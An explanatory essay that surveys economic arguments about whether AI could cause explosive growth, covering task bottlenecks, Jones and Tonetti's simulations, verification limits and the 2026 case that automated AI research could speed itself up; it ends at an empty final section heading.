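In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulated full automation within five years and within twenty. Growth was about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, especially in the five-year case. When they added an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, growth could eventually stop.

Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* (revised 2025), helps explain when such limits matter. Natural resources now account for less than 5% of the value of output. If their share is 5% once machines have replaced labour, and technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 1% ÷ 0.05 = 20% a year. With today's human workforce held constant, the same improvement gives growth of about 1.5%. Resources could become a tighter limit later, but Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration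 first.

In a model where machines take over research while production still needs people, better technology pays for more research machines, but each round brings a smaller gain unless *λ* is at least as large as *β*. Bloom's ratio of *λ* to *β* is one third, far below the threshold of one, so the feedback fades without population growth. The ratio may be above one for chips and AI software, which is why recent arguments focus on AI research.

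The survey also covers rival theories in which something other than a shortage of researchers limits growth. If experiments have to follow one another, adding AI researchers can't speed up research beyond a certain pace. Companies might also stop inventing if rivals replaced each new product before it made a profit. Trammell and Korinek assign no probabilities to any of this.

They checked the data up to 2025 and found no sign that growth was accelerating. They point out that if automated research starts the process, the usual economic statistics might give little warning. Flat growth figures are therefore weak evidence against the theory, but this also makes the theory hard to test in advance.

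### Output as a measure of transformation

World output can miss much of a transformation because it measures goods by their prices. When a product becomes plentiful, its price falls and so does its weight in the total. Benjamin Jones notes that computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, while US productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. New products are also hard to measure because statisticians have no earlier price to compare them with. Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that theory alone cannot determine how much faster measured output would grow after full automation.

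Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that statistical errors could hide explosive growth. They cite an estimate that counting free digital content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. They think it even less likely that a preference for human services would keep measured growth below 30% a year. Even if it did, they add, energy use, chip production or military strength could still grow explosively.

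Output growth could also overstate how much people benefit. Davidson distinguishes the output that humans consume from a total that also includes what AI systems and robots consume, and thinks the total could keep growing at 30% a year for longer than human consumption could. An economy that mostly built robots and data centres in order to build more of them could grow that fast while human living standards hardly changed.

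## The objection that unautomated tasks hold back the rest

In Davidson's model, growth becomes explosive when machines can do every task. Many economists expect people to remain necessary for some tasks for a long time and argue that those tasks will limit everything else. A hospital whose AI diagnoses patients instantly still can't treat more people than its nurses can look after.

The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in the 1960s. A factory worker now makes far more in an hour than one did in 1800, but a string quartet still needs four players and half an hour to play a half-hour piece. Musicians' pay has to rise anyway, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. The parts of the economy where productivity grows slowly then take a growing share of spending, and overall growth falls towards their rate.

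Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this "cost disease" to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They concluded that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. That applies to research as well as production. They accepted that growth could explode if AI fully automated both. Davidson's report used Charles Jones's equation for ideas, and Benjamin Jones reviewed the report.

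Computers are the usual example. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. American growth stayed at about 2% a year as computing became cheaper. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that anyone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might have expected most workers to become obsolete.

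### Why the slowest task decides

How much a slow task matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, usually written *σ*, which measures how readily people switch to a task that has become cheaper. For *n* equally important tasks, a standard formula for total output is:

output = [(*y*₁^*ρ* + *y*₂^*ρ* + ... + *y*ₙ^*ρ*) ÷ *n*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

Each *y* is the amount of one task that gets done. When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so raising one *y* makes its term smaller. A million-fold increase in one task shrinks its term almost to zero, but the other terms don't change, and they set a ceiling on output. When *σ* is 1 or more, output can grow without limit if a single task does. When *σ* is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and the scarcest one determines output.

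At 0.5, the formula is the one for average speed over a journey with legs of equal length. If half the legs take no time, the average speed doubles, but it can't rise further because the remaining legs take as long as before.

Suppose an economy has ten equal tasks, with ten workers on each, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. If five tasks can be done in unlimited amounts without workers, output doubles. If the 50 workers from those tasks then move to the other five, each remaining task has twice as many workers and output doubles again, to four times its original level. If nine tasks can be done without workers, output rises to ten times its original level, or to a hundred times if everyone then moves to the tenth task.

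The table also gives results for an elasticity of 0.3, the value that *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses in the most detailed version of the objection.

| Share of tasks that become free | *σ* = 0.5, workers stay idle | *σ* = 0.5, workers move | *σ* = 0.3, workers stay idle | *σ* = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
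| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7 times | 720 times |

Bottlenecks can therefore rule out endless acceleration and still leave room for a very large change. Once machines do nine of the ten tasks and everyone works on the tenth, further growth depends on how fast people get better at that task. But a hundredfold rise in output would be larger than the rise in world output per person since 1800. Even if the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, moving all the workers to the tenth would raise output tenfold.

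The example makes the optimistic assumption that a former accountant is as good at nursing as an existing nurse. It also leaves out how long the tenfold rise takes. Over twenty years, it would mean growth of 12% a year, but over a century it would mean only 2.3%, which is close to the ordinary rate.

Jones and Tonetti get much smaller gains from their own examples, mainly because those examples automate less work. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If everything it does became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they assume earns a third of national income, would raise output by less than a fifth at 0.3. This assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of nearly half.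 The software figure also covers only what software does today, whereas the argument for transformative AI is that software will take over work that people do now.

### What past automation shows

To find out how much bottlenecks have mattered, Jones and Tonetti asked Deep Research, OpenAI's AI research tool, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each part of the American economy and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

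Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on output, wages and capital. Replacing a worker with a machine adds almost nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost about the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

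They then calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have kept getting better at the same third of the work, while the other two-thirds held output back. In their account, economies grew by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

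This result depends heavily on the AI tool's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half the estimate, the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to as little as 0.1, and the explanation for past growth largely fails. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the "weak link" in their results.

Jones and Tonetti also assume an elasticity below 1 in this exercise rather than testing for one, and they defend the assumption with two kinds of evidence. First, studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values include firms' ability to automate more tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. Second, the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. The share should have risen if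 the elasticity were above 1.

Both are good evidence that past machines did not remove the need for human tasks, but weaker evidence about machines that can learn new tasks. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks doesn't prevent a machine from taking over the slow ones.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use their estimates to simulate future growth. In their model, automation raises output, which funds research. That research improves machines and makes it worthwhile to automate more. They run the model with two rates of improvement.

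If machines keep their historical lead over people, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a May 2026 talk based on newer simulations, Charles Jones showed growth reaching 13% in this scenario. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, which the American economy has not achieved, so its dates are better read as numbers of years after such a change begins.

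They call these two scenarios extremes and expect something in between. For each one, they also consider three possible endings:

- Machines eventually take over every task, and growth explodes.
- People always keep 3% of tasks, and growth finally falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.
- The human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

In the last case, the outcome depends on how strongly extra output feeds back into still more output. Jones and Tonetti summarise this feedback in one number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. It is 2.06 with the computer industry's rate and 0.95 with the historical rate. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, a small error could change whether growth eventually explodes, so the estimate is a weak guide to the distant future. In the January draft, the number for the historical rate was above 1, but projected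 income in 2060 was still only 19% above trend. The slow start is therefore much less sensitive to such errors than the long-run outcome is.

Whether growth starts slowly depends on the scenario, though. The bottlenecks are equally strong in both scenarios, with an elasticity of 0.3, but growth barely changes for decades in one and approaches 10% within twenty years in the other. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how fast machines will improve and take over new tasks.

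### Looking for signs in the data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus reasoned that if information technology were leading towards ever-faster growth, productivity should already be accelerating and capital should be earning a rising share of income. He found few such signs in American data, and the trends he did find were too slow for a singularity to be close.

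His tests are good evidence against an explosion that had already begun by then, but they provide little evidence about one that starts later. At the historical rate of improvement, Jones and Tonetti's three endings look almost the same for 75 years, although one is explosive. Nordhaus also concentrated on whether capital can easily substitute for labour across the economy. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, show that an explosion doesn't require easy substitution at every point, because machines can replace people one task at a time even when the tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

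Daron Acemoglu's estimate covers a much shorter period. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He assumed that AI would affect a little under 5% of the economy's tasks, and multiplied that share by an average cost saving of about 14%. The share is small because he assumed that most tasks AI could help with would not be profitable to automate within the decade. He also thought the 14% might be too high, because most of the available evidence came from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, as Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) explain in *Bridging Distant Ideas*.

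The multiplication is sound, but the result depends on the accuracy of the two numbers that go into it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his estimate. Acemoglu's evidence also predates the large improvements in AI since 2024. More importantly, a forecast in which AI affects less than 5% of the economy doesn't bear on what would happen if AI could do nearly all cognitive work. Someone could accept his figure for 2034 and still expect AGI to transform society whenever it arrives.

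### Human verification as the last bottleneck

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that a bottleneck would remain even if AI became extremely capable, because someone has to check whether an AI system did the right thing and take responsibility for the result. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. The amount of work AI can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can verify.

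This would explain why AI spread first in chat, image generation and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the result in seconds. A legal strategy or a bridge design takes much longer to judge, and its faults may not show for years.

The supply of good checkers may also shrink. Experts usually learn by doing routine work as juniors, and firms that automate that work stop training their future experts. Meanwhile, current experts help train the AI systems that replace them. Using one AI system to check another would save human time, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it gives false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots.

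The longer work takes to check compared with doing it, the tighter this limit is. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person can oversee ten times as much as they could produce alone. If checking takes as long as doing, AI adds very little. Catalini and colleagues present a theoretical argument and do not measure this ratio across the economy. It surely varies a great deal and is probably low for computer-checked proofs like those OpenAI published in October 2026.

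People don't check everything now either. A manager checks a sample of a team's work, and an insurer covers losses from the mistakes that get through. The same methods might work for AI once it has a long enough track record, although many copies of one model could all make mistakes at the same time.

Catalini and colleagues do not expect the need for verification to stop output from growing. They think competition will push firms to use AI whose work nobody has checked, because the firm keeps the profit while others bear much of the risk. Measured output could then soar while much of it was worthless or harmful. The limits on verification would reduce how much people benefit, but society could still change drastically. They also think that better monitoring tools, clearer liability rules and AI-assisted training could help people check more of the work.

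### Whether the last tasks stay human

Removing a bottleneck is profitable because the scarce task commands a high price when everything else is cheap. Charles Jones makes the same point in his talk, but in his model with Tonetti, research improves machines across all tasks at once. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. That should make the acceleration faster than in the simulations.

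High prices don't guarantee a solution, however. Nursing, teaching and building have been expensive for generations, which has given inventors a strong incentive to speed them up, yet they still need many workers. Directed research helps only if the new technology can do the task or make it faster.

Coey also suggests that AI may add to the supply of labour. In Jones and Tonetti's model, human labour grows slowly and limits the growth of everything else. Coey proposes adding digital workers, whose number could grow as fast as people invest in them. He admits that listing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

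Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity, which determines how much human tasks slow the economy, stops mattering in this way once no essential task needs a human. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires, and he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to their different expectations of when general-purpose robots will arrive.

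His evidence for that date is thin. He relies partly on the trend in METR's time horizons and assumes that it extends to physical work, but METR's tasks mostly involve software. Capable robots would also take time to build in large numbers. He accepts that other limits, such as energy, would then become the weak links.

In a model by Farboodi and colleagues, a low elasticity of substitution between tasks makes a bottleneck more severe while it lasts but can also help remove it. AI in the model improves by training on data that firms produce as they work. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy has to keep doing plenty of every task, including those AI is bad at. Data about these difficult tasks therefore keeps accumulating, and machines eventually take over nearly all of them. If the stock of machines is fixed, the last stretch is slow, and each further halving of the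 human share takes longer than the one before. If people can also invest in more machines, growth explodes.

This result is theoretical and doesn't include an estimate of how many years the process would take. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes the bottlenecks.

Firms can sometimes get rid of a task without automating it. Email, for example, made much of the sorting and delivery of letters unnecessary. Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is essential and that the list of tasks never changes. For the car industry, they asked the AI tool to include only tasks that workers performed in 1950 and that the industry still performs today. That excludes every task that firms learned to do without, so the method may overstate how hard bottlenecks are to avoid.

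### How tight the limit is

People who raise the bottleneck objection often stop at the observation that some tasks will remain human. How much this matters depends on how many remain. Jones and Tonetti are unusual in providing enough numbers to work it out. In their figures for 2023, people do 19% of tasks and earn 58% of business income. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at their tasks, that people keep a fixed share forever without getting any better, and that workers move freely between human tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, their formulas then give these ceilings:

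| Share of tasks that people keep | Highest possible output per person, compared with 2023 |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 3 times |
| 5% | about 8.5 times |
| 3% | about 18 times |

The ceilings rest on the same uncertain estimates of automation as the rest of the model, so only their rough size is informative. In the model, a permanent bottleneck could prevent a transformation if people keep a tenth of tasks, but merely cap it if they keep a thirtieth. Nobody has good evidence about which is more likely. Speed matters as much as the size of the ceiling, because an 18-fold rise over 30 years would require growth of about 10% a year, while ordinary growth of 2% would produce the same rise in about 150 years.

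Charles Jones himself expects a large change. In his talk, he said he expects AI to do much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He thinks changes that take 30 years instead of five can still be very large. This puts him closer to the AI-safety community's expectation than to Acemoglu's forecast, although he expects growth to accelerate much more slowly than in Davidson's explosive scenario.

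Jones also argues that bottlenecks do not slow the dangers of AI as they slow its contribution to output. Producing something valuable usually requires every step to work, whereas someone who wants to cause harm only has to make one fail. An AI that was superhuman at software and ordinary at everything else might add little to output, but a criminal could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

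## The 2026 case that automated AI research could speed itself up

Tasks that still need humans may slow an AI company much less than a hospital or a building site, because AI research happens mostly on computers and researchers can often tell quickly whether a change has improved a model. Chan and colleagues argue that companies may therefore automate AI research before most other work, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion. By this they mean that AI would speed up research enough to fit years of AI progress into months or less, not that growth would be infinite.

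The September 2026 paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks. Others work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate AI research. Those authors have seen evidence that outsiders have not, and their employers benefit if investors believe the argument. But the paper also recommends that governments prepare ways to slow the process.

Two of the 22, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had set out most of the argument eighteen months earlier in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Davidson also wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth.

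### Why software comes first

AI progress comes partly from more and better chips and partly from better software, which here means everything except the chips: the training algorithms, the data, the design of the neural network and the programs that let a model use tools. AI could help improve either. But a better chip design can't be used until factories and data centres are ready, which takes years, while a better training method can be used in the next model, and that model can be used for research as soon as it works. Chan and colleagues therefore ask what would happen if software kept improving while the stock of chips stayed roughly the same. This assumption is cautious, because developers would in fact keep buying chips.

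Automation would first bring a jump in research effort, from the thousands of people at leading companies to the equivalent of millions. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed, so a large increase in their number or speed should matter too.

Better software would then enlarge the workforce further. If software kept improving at its current pace, a fixed stock of chips could run a hundred times as many AI researchers within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that much.

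Older technologies have similar loops. Engineers use fast computers to design faster chips, but people have still done much of the design work. If AI did all AI research, each improvement in software would speed up all the work that leads to the next one.

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

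| Papers needed for each doubling of efficiency | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, ... | 2, 3, 4.5, ... | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8, ... | 2, 2, 2, ... | Progress keeps a constant pace |
| 2, 3, 4.5, ... | 2, 1.5, 1.1, ... | Progress speeds up |

Each doubling requires more papers than the last in all three cases. Progress still speeds up in the third case because the workforce doubles each time, while the number of papers needed grows by only 50%.

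### The condition for acceleration

Charles Jones's equation for ideas, which Davidson used in 2021, turns this into a general condition. In the equation, technology grows at a rate of *δ* × *L*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*, where *L* is research labour. Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Once AI does all the research, labour is the computing power available to run it, *C*, multiplied by that efficiency. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

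growth rate of efficiency = *δ* × (*C* × *A*)^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *C* is fixed and the exponent *λ* is larger than the exponent *β*, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress keeps speeding up without extra chips or people. If *β* is larger, the growth rate falls as software improves.

Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, *r* = *λ* ÷ *β*, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. In the three cases in the table, *r* is about 0.6, exactly 1 and about 1.7.

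Ord makes the same substitution but uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + *λ* − *β*. This quantity and the ratio *λ*/*β* both pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but they can otherwise be far apart. With the exponents MacAskill and Moorhouse used for technology in general, *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4, the ratio is 0.31 and Ord's quantity is −0.65.

### What the estimates imply

Nobody can yet measure *r* for a fully automated laboratory, but researchers can estimate it for past human research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of research effort with the growth of efficiency in three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9.

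Chan and colleagues average the exponents behind these estimates, which gives 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, and calculate how fast progress would accelerate:

1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes only 76% as long.
2. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double training efficiency.
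3. The growth rate has to rise about 1.31-fold 8.5 times to become ten times as high. Rounding up to nine doublings gives a total of about 17 months.

After about a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. This holds only if *r* stays at its estimated level and nothing else slows progress.

The starting pace is conservative because it leaves out the initial jump in research effort. Eth and Davidson guess that the first doubling after full automation might take only a month or two. If it takes one month, the same calculation reaches a tenfold pace in less than four months.

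The *λ* value of 1.40 is less conservative, since economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than 2.6 times as fast. If *λ* is 1 and *r* is unchanged, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17, so this assumption affects the result only moderately.

A more important condition is that *r* has to stay high while software becomes about 360 times as efficient on the same chips. Gains of that size have happened before. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, better algorithms had cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. But the computing power available for research grew quickly throughout those years.

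Whether *r* is above or below 1 also matters less than it might seem. If *r* were 1.05 and *λ* were 1, progress would speed up, but it would take about ten years to become ten times as fast. Efficiency would have to double about 70 times by then, a roughly 10²¹-fold improvement, and software would probably reach its limits long before that.

Progress could also be fast for a while if *r* is below 1. In Eth and Davidson's example, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. They think this gain might roughly match a year of current AI progress from all sources, including new chips, and it would come when AI could already replace its own developers.

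### How well anyone knows *r*

Diminishing returns are the most thoroughly studied obstacle, but estimates of them are still very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90% ranges for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these ranges include values well below 1.

Eth and Davidson drew on earlier estimates by Epoch AI, whose central figures were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need. They raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures omit most new abilities and the improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because an explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips. Both adjustments are informed guesses, and 1 is the midpoint of the final range in proportional terms.

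The input data are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. This count omits researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and if their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of *r* is wrong.

The estimates also measure output imperfectly. They use training efficiency, the computing power needed to create a model of a given ability, but the number of AI researchers that can work at once depends on the computing power needed to run them. Developers can use better training to make AI researchers more capable instead of more numerous, and Chan and colleagues assume that this adds to research effort in direct proportion. They call the assumption potentially questionable. It could be too pessimistic, because a brilliant researcher may be impossible to replace with any number of mediocre ones.

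Economists have checked equations of this kind against technologies that improved by a few per cent a year, but an explosion would involve far faster growth and far more researchers. The equation also implies that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in finite time, which cannot be true when some problems have to be solved in order.

Ho and Whitfill themselves warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and they call for experiments. The estimates are also less independent than they might seem from the number of papers, because the same few people wrote many of them. Davidson contributed to both main statements of the argument, and Parker Whitfill is an author of several of the studies that test it.

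### Experiments need chips

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. If AI multiplied the amount of thinking in a laboratory a thousandfold but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new AI researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the standard formula for combining inputs to state the economists' version of the objection. At an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If thinking and experiments have equal weight, the limit is about 5-fold at an elasticity of 0.7 and 2-fold at 0.5. Only the first of these limits allows a tenfold pace.

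Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula and got opposite answers. Which answer is right depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that if they do, the data suggest an explosion through software alone is impossible.

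Better software might not remove this obstacle, even though it reduces the computing power needed for a given experiment. It also makes full-sized training runs more productive, so developers can build more advanced models with the same chips. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much computing power as a full run. If full runs keep using the same amount, the chips can never support more informative experiments than they do now, however efficient the software becomes.

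Small experiments are sometimes enough. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also check each experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and work more on methods that need little computing power. But some of the best ideas look unimpressive in small tests. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives larger gains in big training runs than in small ones.

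That makes past estimates of *r* suspect, because some of the software progress they include may have required more chips. Davidson accepts this in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He writes that if software would improve only half as fast without growth in training compute, the estimate of *r* should be halved, which could very plausibly block an explosion. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would put all three below 1, at 0.6 to 0.95. Nobody has good evidence on how large the correction should be, so this is the weakest part of the case for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The objection would matter less if AI also sped up chip production, but the process would then have to wait for factories.

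### Data

Developers have trained language models on much of the useful text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of such text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. People may also be unable to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

An AI system can learn from practice instead of examples when a computer can score the results. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that mastered chess in four hours by playing in simulation. Much of AI research allows similar practice, because an AI system can change a training method, run it and measure whether the new model is better.

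Davidson argues in his 2026 post that a shortage of text wouldn't stop an explosion, because more efficient software by definition reaches the same ability with less computing power and less data. He takes two other problems more seriously.

Companies now use human experts to improve their training data. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist, by thinking about each one for a long time or by designing harder problems whose answers it can check.

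AI models also learned current methods partly from the millions of explanations, tutorials and programs that people have written. When an AI system invents a new method, no such material will exist yet. Today's models need far more examples than people do, so a few papers by the inventor would not teach them the method well. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods it invented itself.

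Davidson replies that these problems make every step harder by about the same amount. If each doubling takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, the whole process takes 50% longer, but each doubling is still shorter than the one before. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time an explosion takes.

The reply depends on the handicap staying constant. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress would stop accelerating if the handicap grew by more than about 31% with each doubling, and nobody has measured whether it would grow. Davidson also concedes that a lack of suitable data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Companies have plenty of examples of code but few of good judgement about which ideas to pursue.

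### Tasks that AI researchers cannot do

That judgement, which researchers call taste, is one task that could stay human for a long time. It could then limit AI research as nursing could limit a hospital. Progress would still speed up, because people would have more time for judgement once AI did the coding and ran the experiments. But progress could not keep speeding up unless AI took over more and more of the remaining work.

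In a 2026 paper on feedback between different kinds of research, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out when automation would be enough to cause an "explosion", in the strict mathematical sense that quantities such as research labour or economic output reach infinity in finite time. As Chan and colleagues summarise the result, sufficiently fast automation could trigger an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. The human share of the work has to shrink fast enough that the limit it imposes keeps rising ahead of progress.

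The result applies to an economy in which AI automates research on both software and hardware, so it doesn't show that automating software research alone would be enough. It is also theoretical, and no one has data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow the rest.

### Training runs and the length of a cycle

The largest training runs can take three months or more. In the calculation that reaches a tenfold pace in 17 months, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes about two weeks. If every advance needed a new three-month run, each model would have to be roughly 64 times as efficient as its predecessor to keep that pace.

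Developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one. They could also shorten training runs with better software. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training becomes 30 times as efficient. A developer uses a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about three weeks, and the remaining factor of ten to make the model larger. Developers partly choose how long training takes, and a company that expected its model to be out of date within weeks would have a strong reason to shorten it. There is no direct evidence on how much any of these methods could reduce the wait.

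Ord shows why the length of a cycle matters so much. AI improves in steps, and a new system contributes only once it is ready. The usual equations instead treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency immediately helped produce the next. Ord calls the time between steps the generation time.

Suppose that a system's ability starts at 1 and every three months grows by the square of its current value. It goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after fifteen months it reaches about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, which multiplies ability by the same factor at each step, but ability is still finite at every date. If the same rule operated continuously, ability would become infinite after three months.

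Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many cycles fit into that time, so the cycles have to shrink quickly towards zero. If the second cycle takes a half of the first cycle's time, the third takes a third, the fourth takes a quarter, and so on, the total time still grows without limit. If the cycles shrink fast enough, the gain from each can be small, provided that the gains add up to an unlimited total.

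Real cycles probably can't get that short. In Ord's examples, an AI agent rewrites the program around it in seconds, but a better training method takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. The shortest cycles improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so their gains would soon run out.

He thinks it more plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaced people and the cycles shortened, then settle into exponential growth at a much higher rate, and finally level off.

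Ord's result also limits what an estimate of *r* can establish. Whether growth heads for infinity depends on the entire future relationship between ability and improvement, but researchers can measure only the past relationship. A value above 1 is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but *r* could fall later or the cycles could stop getting shorter.

### From better AI to new technology

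At the end of a software explosion, AI could be extremely good at AI research but still inexperienced at most other work. The equation measures how much AI labour a given set of chips can provide. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make AI good at tasks whose results nobody can score clearly.

Davidson expects AI to catch up quickly. The learning algorithm behind AlphaZero can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained only on chess plays Go badly. An explosion could similarly produce an algorithm that learns new jobs from as few examples as a person needs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. He guesses that AI could learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

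He acknowledges that companies might refuse to share data that gives them an edge over competitors, and that employees might resist training their replacements. The method also works best for jobs that many people already do. Recordings cannot contain the results of experiments nobody has run, and physical jobs would still require robots.

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, are more cautious than he is elsewhere. They think AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to adapt. Even AI that was superhuman at everything might not speed up technology very much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and complying with regulations would still take time. They still think an explosion could bring medical cures, and perhaps machines that build objects atom by atom, years or decades sooner.

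Delays in the physical world could also make the change more dangerous, because they would slow some defences more than the threats. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

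## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

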